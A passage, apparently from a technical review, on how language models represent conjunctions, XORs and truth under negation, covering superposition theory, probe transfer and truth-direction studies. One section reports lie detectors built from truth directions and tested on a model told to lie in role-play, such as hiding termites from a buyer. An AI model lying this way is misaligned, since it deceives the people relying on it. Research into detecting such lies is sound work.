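In a language model the inputs are usually in superposition too, so reading them introduces errors into every neuron. The theorem for this case gives a width of about $\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, but the paper's abstract gives a larger one, $m^{2/3}$.

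Errors also build up when one layer's conjunctions feed the next. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert correction layers that push each reading back towards 0 or 1. With these layers, a network of width $n$ can emulate a logical circuit of width about $n^{1.5}$ on almost all sparse inputs. Earlier experiments on GPT-2 small found plateaus where small changes to an activation barely altered the output, which Hänni and colleagues consider weak evidence that real models correct errors. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites newer perturbation experiments that suggest large language models correct errors in individual features.

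### A limit on the savings

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, ask how few neurons a network needs to compute many ANDs. They argue mostly by counting. They consider a single network design that must be able to compute any list of $m'$ pairwise ANDs, given the right weights. Different lists need different weights, so the weights must contain at least enough bits to specify the list.

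For a list of a million ANDs, specifying the order alone takes about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, that is 2.3 million weights, or one square matrix about 1,520 neurons wide. In general, the number of bits grows as $m' \log m'$. If the network has a fixed number of square weight matrices and a fixed precision, the number of neurons must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$. A network $n$ neurons wide can therefore compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ conjunctions from such a list. These growth rates hold even if the network is wrong on a fixed minority of the test inputs. Storing which of $m'$ features are active can take far fewer neurons, since about $\log m'$ dimensions can be enough.

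Adler and Shavit also give a construction that needs about $\sqrt{m'} \log m'$ neurons, close to the minimum. When each concept appears in only a few conjunctions, they assign a random set of neurons to each conjunction and route both of its inputs there. Hänni and colleagues instead assign a random set of neurons to each concept and compute each conjunction on the neurons its two concepts share. Adler and Shavit's basic construction allows only two concepts to be present at a time, and the network size needed to allow more grows exponentially with their number.

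Hänni and colleagues compute all pairs with a width below Adler and Shavit's minimum, but Shi and colleagues explain that the results don't conflict. Computing all pairs is one fixed task, so the weights don't have to select particular pairs. The readouts do that, and they don't count towards the width. For a later layer to use a particular set of conjunctions, its weights have to specify that set.

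### What trained toy networks do

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks on universal AND to see whether they would learn the construction. The main setup had 100 inputs, with exactly three on in each example, and one layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons. A linear readout had to produce all 4,950 pairwise ANDs. In any example, most pairs have neither input on, so Newgas weighted the loss to make pairs with zero, one and two inputs on count equally. Each input had its own coordinate, so only neurons were in short supply.

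Every neuron in the networks had a substantial weight for every input, rather than for a sparse subset. The weights took only two values, roughly 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no apparent pattern. For any pair of inputs A and B, this divides the neurons into four classes. The table follows Newgas's simplified account, with a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs on, and adds each class's interaction.

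| Weights for A and B | Share of neurons | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1 | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1, −0.25 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| −0.25, 0.1 | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.10 |
| −0.25, −0.25 | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Adding the first and last rows, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by four gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is AND. The neurons in the first row respond most strongly to A and B together but contribute nothing to the interaction, which comes from the neurons that a negative weight pushes below zero. Other combinations of the same four classes give other logical functions, including XOR.

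Other active inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over all 1,000 neurons. The network kept this dense solution even when it had enough neurons to give each pair its own neuron. When the inputs were less sparse, with about 10 or more of the 100 active, some networks instead settled on about $0.4(a+b)$ for each pair, which adds the two inputs without any interaction between them. This happened especially when the network had no more neurons than inputs.

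Newgas estimates that the variance of the readout error is proportional to $s^2/n$ for the dense solution and $s/(\sqrt{n}\log^2 m)$ for the sparse construction, where $s$ is the number of active inputs and $n$ the number of neurons. The dense solution should therefore have less readout error in large networks with few active inputs. This explains little about the trained network, because at its size the construction's formula for the connection probability, $\log^2 m/\sqrt{n}$, gives 0.67 with natural logarithms, which is not sparse, and more than 1 with base 2, which is not a valid probability. Newgas also gives weight decay as a reason for the dense solution, and this applies at any size. Weight decay penalises large weights during training, which favours spreading a computation over many small ones.

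Other training setups lead to other solutions. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) describes networks in which each conjunction has its own set of neurons. Shi and colleagues report that the signs of the weights show this pattern in small networks trained on a limited list of ANDs.

What a network learns also depends on the loss function. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. When trained on squared error, it handled half the inputs perfectly and ignored the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more, it handled all 100 about equally well. Each input used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. This assignment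 of neurons to inputs resembles the random subsets in Hänni and colleagues' construction, but the task involves no conjunctions, so the result shows only that training can produce this kind of sharing.

### Conjunctions nobody trained for

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable. Each neuron has a random positive or negative weight for each concept and no bias. The readout for "A and B" adds the outputs of neurons whose weights for A and B have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs. When both concepts are present, their contributions reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second, so the first group has a higher average output after the ReLU. When at most one is present, the two groups have the same average and the readout is close to zero. The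 error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of neurons.

Newgas saw something similar in practice. With the first layer frozen at random values and only the readout trained, the readout weights formed much the same pattern. Training the first layer lowered the loss only by a constant factor.

So a layer can make many more conjunctions readable than it has neurons, sometimes without any training. This doesn't show that a language model computes the conjunctions people care about, such as "bleach and ammonia", or that later layers use them. A successful probe for "bleach and ammonia" could be picking up a by-product of random mixing, so Shi and colleagues want evidence about what the model does with the feature downstream. *The Ball and the Box* notes that several mechanisms can work with far fewer dimensions than features, so the number of dimensions doesn't settle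 the question either.

The theory also assumes that each concept is either on or off, and that few are on at once. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real features may be continuous or dense, and that their whole view of the computation could be confused.

### Multiplying instead of thresholding

Many current language models use MLPs that pass one weighted sum through a nonlinear function and multiply the result by a second weighted sum. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2024) studies a version without the nonlinear function, called a *bilinear* MLP. If one weighted sum, $a$, measures concept A and the other, $b$, measures concept B, their product $ab$ is an AND of the two concepts.

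For any output direction, a bilinear MLP computes $x^\top Q x$, where $x$ is the input activation and $Q$ is a symmetric matrix that comes directly from the weights. If the input is $x_0 + a\,v_A + b\,v_B$, the interaction between A and B in that output is

$$2\,v_A^\top Q\, v_B.$$

One can calculate this interaction from the weights and the two concept directions without running any text through the layer. It doesn't depend on $x_0$, so other concepts in the text don't change it. In the ReLU construction, however, the interaction weakens as more concepts are present.

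Pearce and colleagues used this to trace how a small transformer handles negation. The model had six layers and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of its MLPs and calculated the interactions between the latents. One output latent in layer 4 activated on words such as "not" and "never" and made positive words such as "good" more likely. Its strongest inputs were latents for negation and latents that favour negative words such as "bad". The negation latents interacted strongly with the negative-word latents, but latents in both groups hardly interacted with themselves, so the output latent needed both kinds of input. When the story made "bad" likely, a "not" switched the prediction to "good".

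The matrix $Q$ for this latent had one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. A single product has just this pattern, because

$$ab = \tfrac14(a+b)^2 - \tfrac14(a-b)^2.$$

An approximation using only the two corresponding eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the latent's activation, rising to 0.76 at large activation values.

The researchers say they cherry-picked this example. They also tested three bilinear language models more broadly and found that, for most output latents, an approximation from two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with the actual activation on inputs where the latent was active. A few combinations of inputs therefore account for much of what activates a typical latent. The method requires meaningful directions to start from, which in deep models usually come from SAEs, and the formula isn't exact for the MLPs in most current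 models. Polynomial decoders for SAEs also multiply feature strengths.

### Attention heads

Attention can form conjunctions between concepts at different tokens. An *attention head* gives each pair of tokens a score of the form $x_i^\top M x_j$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are their activations and $M$ is a matrix of learned weights. If concepts A and B have directions $v_A$ and $v_B$, the score includes the strength of A at one token times the strength of B at the other, weighted by $v_A^\top M v_B$. The head then converts the scores for one token into proportions that add up to 1 and copies information from the other tokens in those proportions. In "the brakes are unpredictable", a head could give a high score to the pair "unpredictable" and "brakes", and so copy information about brakes to the later word.

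A head has far fewer dimensions than the full activation, so it can't keep many such pairings separate. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) constructs sets of heads with the pairings divided among them to limit interference. In a preliminary toy study, *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) gave a head more features than it had room for. Most of the head's directions still matched a single feature, but several features shared the weakest direction. The model couldn't distinguish those features, so it could match one with another's partner, in effect responding to a conjunction that wasn't there.

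It is still a hypothesis that heads in language models share their work in this way. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) proposes that the basic units of attention are spread over several heads, and finds that about 25 percent of its learned units are. The researchers trained the decomposition that produced these units, so the figure could partly reflect their method. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) offers indirect evidence from a small model whose second-layer heads placed only about 0.8 of their attention on the correct token. Sharpening one head's attention while the others stayed active often made the model worse. The heads evidently depend on one another, but they could do so without sharing features.

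## Exclusive-or features and probes that fail when another concept changes

A linear probe can compute the XOR of two concepts only if their representations interact. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (January 2024), Sam Marks found that linear probes could read the XOR of even unrelated concepts from a language model. Most researchers had expected such interactions only between related concepts, if anywhere. If every pair of concepts interacts this way, a probe for one concept that was trained while another stayed fixed should fail when the other changes, yet probes often keep working.

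### How the dispute began

The dispute began with research on contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding a model's representation of truth without labelled examples. CCS presents each question in two versions, one answered "true" and the other "false". It subtracts each version's average activation from the activations for that version, which removes the difference between the two answer words. Then it searches for a probe that gives confident and opposite outputs for the two versions.

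Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Rohin Shah, added an irrelevant word, either "banana" or "shed", to every question. CCS then sometimes learned to tell "banana" from "shed" instead of true from false. Marks didn't see how it could, because CCS compares two versions of each question and penalises a probe that gives both the same output. Both versions contain the same added word, so a probe for "banana" would be penalised.

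Shah replied that the probe was computing "banana XOR false". On a "banana" question, this is 1 for the version answered "true" and 0 for the version answered "false". On a "shed" question, the values are reversed. The two outputs are always opposite, as CCS requires, and which version gets the 1 shows which irrelevant word the question contains. Subtracting the averages removes the direction that separates "true" from "false", but not the XOR direction.

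The explanation works only if the model makes this XOR linearly readable. Shah thought it might, because a model with separate directions for two features and their XOR can compute any logical function of the two as a weighted sum. He expected the pattern to recur elsewhere, though he called this speculation and did not claim that it held for every pair of features. Marks formulated the stronger claim that models linearly represent the XORs of arbitrary features. He ran his experiments to refute Shah but ended up agreeing with him.

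### The experiment with Alice and Bob

Marks tested LLaMA-2-13B on 1,500 statements, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and their negations. He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and their negations and "Bob:" in front of the rest, so the data covered all eight combinations of three binary features (speaker, negation and truth). He recorded the layer 14 activation at the final full stop, trained probes on 80 percent of the statements and tested them on the rest.

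The model has no obvious use for "Alice XOR not", but a linear probe could classify it. Marks found probes for XORs with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in every case he tried, far above the 75 percent that two purely additive features allow. He also tried putting the names at the end of the statements, and replacing the statements with random generated text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

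In one variation, he subtracted the average representation of the negated statements from each negated statement, and did the same for the non-negated ones. A linear probe could no longer detect negation, but it could still detect the XOR of negation with speaker or with truth. Since a linear probe can't detect XOR when one concept only strengthens or weakens the other's direction, the speaker direction must have rotated when "not" appeared.

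As a control, Marks shuffled the values within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys what the model learned but keeps many statistical properties of the weights. Probes could still read speaker and negation, as expected, because a given word still produces the same embedding every time. The probe for their XOR no longer exceeded 75 percent accuracy.

Some accuracies were well below 50 percent, which made other researchers suspicious. The probes had 5,120 coordinates but only 2,400 training statements. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) explains Cover's theorem that a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of a set of points when there are at most twice as many points as dimensions. Accuracy on the training statements is therefore uninformative here, and a probe with no real signal to find will fit chance patterns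 in the sample.

On a balanced dataset, chance correlations in the training set tend to reverse in the test set. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false, and the training set happens to contain all five true ones and three of the false ones. A probe that learns "India means true" will misclassify the remaining two, which are both false. Negations add to the problem, because a statement and its negation have the same speaker but opposite truth values and opposite values of "Alice XOR not". A probe that memorises one will tend to get the other wrong.

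All of this lowers test accuracy, so it can't explain the nearly perfect XOR probes, but it could have hidden a weak XOR signal in the shuffled network. Marks later ran the probes on 10,000 generated texts to check the low scores, and said that a thorough follow-up would need features that a probe can clearly read and that are not single words.

### Why readable XORs should break probes

Suppose a probe learns to detect A from texts in which B is always absent. In those texts "A XOR B" has the same value as A, so the probe can't distinguish them. When B is present, "A XOR B" is the opposite of A.

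Marks worked out what a probe would do if A and "A XOR B" were equally prominent. Suppose the activation has three coordinates, for A, B and "A XOR B", each 1 for true and −1 for false. The training texts, which all lack B, lie at $(-1,-1,-1)$ without A and $(1,-1,1)$ with A. The probe learns the direction between these points, $(1,0,1)$, which gives equal weight to A and to the XOR. Texts with B lie at $(-1,1,1)$ and $(1,1,-1)$, and both score zero. The probe is therefore right on 100 percent of texts like those it was trained on, but only 50 percent of texts with B.

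The four means give $u = (2,0,2)$ and $u+w = (2,0,-2)$, so A's two conditional directions are at right angles. The same failure occurs when the means are placed at random in a high-dimensional space.

B could be anything that the training texts hold constant, such as being about geography. If the claim about arbitrary XORs were true and XORs were as prominent as other features, a probe would transfer only if its training texts varied in every feature that the model makes linearly readable. Avoiding correlations between A and B would not be enough, because a B that never varies is already uncorrelated with A.

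Shah thought this was a known kind of failure. When B is constant, A and "A XOR B" are perfectly correlated, and researchers already knew that a learner can learn the wrong one of two correlated features. In his earlier research, agents trained in a game where monsters were almost always present learned to collect shields, and kept doing so when there were no monsters. Marks accepted that one could describe the problem this way but thought it was harder to fix, because a researcher can make shields useless during training but can't control for every logical function of every irrelevant feature.

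XORs could also make a probe look more sophisticated than it is. One common CCS prompt shows a film review and then claims that its sentiment is positive or negative. If a probe can read "contains 'awesome' XOR contains 'positive'" from a small model's activations, it can often tell whether the claim is correct even if the model hasn't understood the review.

### Why probes often transfer anyway

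The XOR argument alone predicts that a truth probe will fail both when the speaker changes and when statements are negated. In Marks's experiments, a probe trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, but transfer from plain to negated statements was much worse. A probe can also fail on negated statements because it never detected truth. *Representation in large language models* (2025) recounts Levinstein and Herrmann's view that such probes learn something that only correlates with truth in the training data.

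The most likely reason probes transfer well is that XOR directions carry less variance. In LLaMA-2-13B, negation lay along the first principal component and speaker along the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth component onwards.

The three-coordinate example shows how much this matters. Let the XOR coordinate be $s$ or $-s$ instead of 1 or −1. The probe then learns the direction $(1,0,s)$. When B is present, the gap between its average scores with and without A is

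$$\frac{1-s^2}{1+s^2}$$

times as large as in training. The XOR affects the numerator only through $s^2$, because a weaker XOR direction both gets less weight in the probe and varies less in the texts. At $s=\tfrac12$, the XOR has a quarter of A's variance and the gap is still 60 percent of its original size. The table adds random scatter with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every coordinate.

| XOR variance relative to A | Probe for A, B absent | Same probe, B present | Probe for XOR |
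|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | over 99.9% | 20% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | over 99.9% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | over 99.9% | 77% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.4% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 94% |

A nearly perfect XOR probe is therefore compatible with nearly perfect transfer. Shah similarly replied that if A's direction is strong enough, it outweighs the reversed XOR, and the probe is only slightly less confident.

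A year later, Newgas gave a related explanation based on the size of a probe's weights. In his toy network for pairwise ANDs, reading XOR takes larger weights than reading a single input. His simplified account divides the neurons into four classes. Reading one input takes total weights of 4, −4, 8/3 and −8/3 on these classes, while reading XOR takes 0, 20/3, 20/3 and −40/3. If each total is spread evenly over the neurons in its class, the sum of squared weights is more than 12 times larger for XOR. Most training methods for probes penalise large weights, so they favour the single input.

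With the same simplified numbers, a probe can still transfer in this network. If one trains a difference-in-means probe for the first input while the second is off, and then switches the second on, the gap between the probe's scores with the first input on and off is still 87 percent of its original size. The threshold is less reliable because the second input alone scores just below it, so even a little noise would cause errors until someone moved the threshold.

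Newgas notes that the preference for single inputs may reverse for some networks if the penalty applies to the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares.

Neither account explains why ordinary features should have more variance than XORs, and Marks regarded this as a large gap. Shah suggested that features that help the model predict text get more of its resources, such as larger weights. A simulation by Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, supports a version of this idea. They trained a network to recover two hidden numbers from a scrambled input, then measured how much of the variance in its activations the two numbers explained linearly. With 1,024 neurons, the share was 78 percent without weight decay and 99 percent with strong weight decay. Their explanation is that reading from a low-variance direction takes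 large weights, so a penalty on large weights pushes useful information into high-variance directions. The simulation included neither XORs nor language, but if language models behave the same way, features that later layers use would end up with more variance than features that nothing uses.

### How many XORs could there be?

Marks also worried about how many features this would imply. If a model makes the XOR of any two readable features readable, it should also make XORs of those XORs readable. $N$ features have about $2^N$ such combinations, so models would represent far more features than researchers had supposed.

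A mathematical reply to his post ruled out the extreme version. For $n$ features that vary freely, making every possible XOR readable without error takes at least about $2^{n/2}$ dimensions, so an activation with 5,120 dimensions could do this for at most 24 features. Making only the pairwise XORs readable takes far fewer dimensions, because 24 features have only 276 pairs but almost 17 million combinations.

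Shah guessed that models represent many XORs of two features but few XORs of three or more. If XORs arise by accident, the effect should weaken as more features are involved, and if they arise because they are useful, XORs of many features are rarely worth computing. Marks did not find the second argument convincing, because the two-feature XOR "Alice XOR not" already looked useless. A model that computes useless XORs of two features, but not of more, would need some way to treat ordinary features and XORs differently.

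"Arbitrary" was a strong word, given that Marks tested only a handful of features. Most were individual words, which are easy for a model to track. One commenter predicted that less prominent features would appear in fewer XORs.

### Chance, useful computation or interference

The simplest explanation is that many layers of nonlinear mixing could make XORs readable by accident. The shuffled network is evidence against this, since it had the same architecture but its XOR probe never beat the baseline. However, when Fabien Roger passed artificial inputs through ten random ReLU layers, XORs were readable if the input contained many copies of each feature, but not if each feature appeared only once. With more copies, fewer distinct features share the same neurons, so each pair's interaction stands out more. Roger thought that language models often store features redundantly, but perhaps not as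 much as his test required.

High probe accuracy doesn't rule out chance. In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, a linear probe recovered both hidden numbers almost perfectly from an untrained network once it had about 100 neurons. The untrained network differed from a trained one in how much of its variance the numbers explained, which was only about 20 percent with 1,024 neurons. They recommend measuring this share and testing whether the probe transfers to new conditions. Their results for pretrained vision models fell between those for a random network and those for a network organised mainly around the probed features.

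A second possibility is that the model computes XORs, or something close to them, because they are useful. XORs with "not" are clearly useful because negation reverses the truth of a statement. This doesn't explain "true XOR banana", but the model might compute many combinations in its early layers, before it has processed the text enough to select the relevant ones. One commenter predicted that such speculative features would disappear from models trained to be sparse or to imitate a larger model.

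The model also doesn't have to compute XOR itself, because

$$A \text{ XOR } B = A + B - 2\,(A \text{ AND } B).$$

If a model stores "first name Michael AND last name Jordan" along a separate direction, a probe can also read the XOR of the two names. The conjunction "Alice AND not" has no comparable meaning, but the model might have many useful features that correlate slightly with it, and a probe could add up their signals. Marks thought this was the most likely explanation but found it unsatisfying, because nearly perfect accuracy would require a great many such features or a few remarkably clean ones.

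The third explanation is interference. The model may compute A slightly differently when B is present, because both computations use some of the same parts. An attention head has a fixed amount of attention to distribute, so a head that carries information about both A and B may carry less about A when B is also present. Neurons that respond to both may saturate. A probe can use the resulting change in A's direction to read XOR, even if the change is small, as long as it is consistent. This explanation fits the low variance of the XOR directions and doesn't require the model to use them.

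Newgas's network shows that an XOR can arise as a by-product of other computations, since the network wasn't trained to produce one. It doesn't show whether interference or useful conjunctions matter more in a language model. The shuffled network doesn't show this either, because shuffling destroys both. The interference explanation predicts that features that share attention heads or neurons should interact more than features that don't, which could be tested. The commenter who proposed it also suggested building a network by hand to compute many features but no XORs, then checking whether probes can still find XORs.

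### Replications and newer models

The attempts to repeat the result were informal and gave weaker signals. One researcher put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of 100,000 Amazon reviews and tested an unnamed internal model. Probes for the speaker and for the review's sentiment were each more than 90 percent accurate, but the XOR probe reached only 75 percent at the best layer. The researcher reported this with low confidence. It may not be a complete failure, because errors in classifying sentiment lower the baseline. With perfect accuracy on the speaker and 90 percent on sentiment, purely additive features would allow an XOR accuracy of about 70 percent. Still, 75 percent is far below the result for LLaMA-2-13B. The dataset was also much larger, and sentiment is a property of a whole review rather than a single word.

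A follow-up project, *geometry of truth*, adapted Marks's code to the Pythia models, which come with saved copies from different stages of training. In a reply under Marks's post, researchers reported that in Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, XOR accuracy exceeded 75 percent only in the last layer at training step 16,000. A single result above 75 percent is weak evidence among so many combinations of layer and training step.

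No test of the arbitrary-XOR claim on a language model appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), which measures linear decoding and cross-condition transfer for all 35 ways of splitting eight conditions into two equal groups, much as Bernardi and colleagues did with monkeys. But it examines inference, not whether models combine unrelated features.

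The same method would suit Marks's question well because his three features also produce eight conditions. The 35 divisions include the three features themselves, their three pairwise XORs and the XOR of all three. Testing the other 28 would show whether XORs are unusually readable or whether the model makes almost any division of the texts readable.

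## Truth and negation as a direction that depends on a second concept

The direction for truth changes when a sentence contains "not", and researchers have studied this conditional direction more closely than any other. For example, "Paris is not in France" is true exactly when its base statement, "Paris is in France", is false. The truth of a sentence is therefore the XOR of two features, whether its base statement is true and whether it contains a negation.

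The dependence of truth on negation first showed up in work on lie detectors. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, using only affirmative statements. Levinstein and Herrmann found that it failed on negated ones. Marks and Tegmark showed that a probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements could transfer to new topics, but left open whether models have one general truth direction or several narrow ones. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) addressed this by splitting the effect of truth into a part that stays the same under negation and a part that reverses.

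### The four truth directions

The affirmative truth direction, $t_A$, is the mean activation for true affirmative statements minus the mean for false ones. The negated truth direction, $t_N$, is the same difference for negated statements. Two further directions combine them:

$$t_G=\tfrac12(t_A+t_N),\qquad t_P=\tfrac12(t_A-t_N).$$

The general truth direction, $t_G$, points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction, $t_P$, does so only in affirmative sentences, and in negated ones it runs the opposite way. (Polarity is the grammatical term for whether a sentence is affirmative or negated.)

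In the four-cell notation, with truth as concept A and negation as concept B, $t_A$ is $u$ and $t_N$ is $u+w$. So

$$w=t_N-t_A=-2\,t_P,$$

and $t_P$ is the interaction vector with its sign reversed and its length halved. The general direction $t_G$ is $u+w/2$, the balanced difference in means for truth.

| Sentence | Base statement | Sentence is | Along $t_G$ | Along $t_P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
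| Paris is in France | true | true | + | + |
| Paris is in Italy | false | false | − | − |
| Paris is not in France | true | false | − | + |
| Paris is not in Italy | false | true | + | − |

The signs along $t_P$ match the truth of the base statement in every row. This helps explain why "truth XOR negation" was one of the XORs that Marks found readable in the Alice and Bob experiment, since its value depends only on whether the base statement is true.

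Which direction counts as the interaction depends on the two concepts one starts with. For base truth and negation, the same algebra gives an interaction vector of $-2\,t_G$. Without $t_G$, the effects of these two concepts would add, and no single linear probe could read the truth of both affirmative and negated statements. For truth and negation, the interaction comes from $t_P$. If $t_P$ were absent, their effects would add, and a probe trained on affirmative statements would also rank negated ones correctly.

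### The 2024 measurements

Bürger and colleagues collected true and false statements on six topics, including the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the symbols of chemical elements. They inserted "not" to make a negated version of each statement. They then recorded activations from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct at the final token in layer 12, where true and false statements differed most relative to their scatter. To find the two directions, they fitted

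$$x\approx\mu+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P,$$

where $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and $\mu$ is the average activation for that topic and polarity. In this scaling, $w$ is $-4\,t_P$.

Across all statements, $t_G$ separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.98. On topics left out of the fit, $t_P$ had an AUROC near 1 for affirmative statements and near 0 for negated ones. $t_A$ separated true from false well for affirmative statements but not for negated ones.

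The researchers also checked how many directions they needed. They subtracted the average activation for each topic and polarity, then averaged the activations for true and false statements separately to remove variation unrelated to truth. Two principal components explained more than 60 percent of the remaining variance, and their cosines with $t_G$ and $t_P$ were 0.98 and 0.97. The same two components explained only about 10 percent of the variance in the raw activations. Adding German translations and sentences joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a prominent third component. Five other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, gave similar results.

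There are at least two directions, and there may be more. When the researchers removed both, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities but failed on other topics, presumably because it had found features that go with truth only in statements about cities. Training the probe on "and" sentences as well let it generalize again to "and" and "or" sentences on other topics, which suggests that such sentences contain some additional structure.

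Their lie detector used $t_G$ together with a polarity direction, because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds. They trained it and three other methods on simple factual statements, then compared them.

| Method | Accuracy on unseen topics | Accuracy on lies in role-play |
|---|---|---|
| $t_G$ and polarity | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Difference in means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
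| Logistic regression probe | 94.6% | 79% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8% | 73% |

Difference in means does nearly as well as the new method because, on balanced data, it finds almost the same direction as $t_G$.

In the role-play test, the model played characters such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites. The researchers set aside 104 ambiguous or unsuitable replies, which left 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful answers. Lies and truthful answers separated almost perfectly along $t_G$, so most of the detector's errors came from a misplaced threshold. A detector could also score well by recognising that the character had a reason to lie. The researchers checked for this, but the model gave only six honest answers in scenarios with such an incentive, too few for a firm conclusion.

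True and false number comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", separated along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$. This complicates the idea that $t_P$ represents base truth, because these sentences are affirmative and a general direction for base truth should have separated them too. Bürger and colleagues infer that the model does not class every statement as affirmative or negated. Another possibility is that $t_P$ reflects whether the model has learned to associate two things, such as Paris and France. Comparing two numbers does not rely on such an association.

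### A third direction in Llama-2

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, reached a similar conclusion without using truth labels. They took contrast-consistent search, the unsupervised method behind the dispute over XORs, and replaced its training procedure with an eigenvalue calculation. For each city, they wrote four sentences placing it in the right or wrong country, with or without "not". They computed the difference in activations for each of the six pairs of sentences, then looked for directions along which these differences varied much more than the activations themselves.

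In layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, the first direction separated true sentences from false ones. The second separated sentences by the truth of the base statement, as $t_P$ does, and the third by polarity. Bürger and colleagues found two directions rather than three because they subtracted the averages for affirmative and negated statements separately, which removes the polarity difference.

Each of the three directions lined up with a recognisable feature, which is the informative result. Any two of these features determine the third by XOR, so the four group means involve an interaction whichever two we treat as basic. The directions are at right angles because of the method, since the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can always be chosen to be orthogonal. There are no more than three because four group means can't differ in more than three dimensions.

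### From a conditional to a general direction

Bürger and colleagues studied one layer of each model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the share of truth-related variance each direction explains changes with depth. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 0.38 of this variance and $t_G$ about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues used in a closely related model, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$, whose share was falling.

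These shares roughly determine the angle between the two conditional directions. If $t_A$ and $t_N$ are equally long, $t_G$ and $t_P$ are at right angles and

$$\cos(t_A,t_N)=\frac{\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2}{\lVert t_G\rVert^2+\lVert t_P\rVert^2}.$$

Substituting the shares for the squared lengths gives about −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. A probe trained on affirmative statements should therefore rank false negated statements above true ones in early layers, do no better than chance around layer 12, and begin to transfer after that.

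The probes broadly followed this pattern. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on other such statements. In layers 4 to 10, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so it almost always ranked false ones above true ones. By the middle layers, the probes transferred well.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace found in 2024 reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing. They describe the early probes as detecting polarity, but polarity alone can't separate true from false affirmative statements. Base truth, meaning the truth of a statement before negation, can separate them, and it also produces the reversal on negated statements. The early layers seem to represent the association between Paris and France, and the effect of "not" on the sentence's truth becomes prominent only later.

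On this account, the dependence of truth on negation is an intermediate stage that later layers resolve by combining base truth with negation. Removing this interaction creates another. Base truth and negation are nearly additive in the early layers. In later layers, truth and negation are nearly additive instead, and the direction for base truth reverses when a sentence contains "not".

The measurements are consistent with this sequence but don't establish that later layers compute $t_G$ from the earlier $t_P$. The probes covered only the final token, so the model could also compute $t_G$ at another token and copy it to the final one by attention. Neither Bürger and colleagues nor Poulis and colleagues changed the activations along the two directions to test the effect on later layers or the model's answers. The shares are also relative, so the share of $t_P$ could fall without $t_P$ getting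 shorter.

### The same reversal in a small model

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) measured the two conditional directions using true and false versions of each fact, in both affirmative and negated form. At layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, halfway through the network, the cosine between $t_A$ and $t_N$ was −0.415. If $t_A$ and $t_N$ are equally long, the squared length of $t_P$ is about 2.4 times that of $t_G$.

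The truth direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on held-out affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. At the same layer, the general truth direction $t_G$ had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements. A general truth direction can therefore separate true from false statements even when the interaction between truth and negation is larger than the general truth effect.

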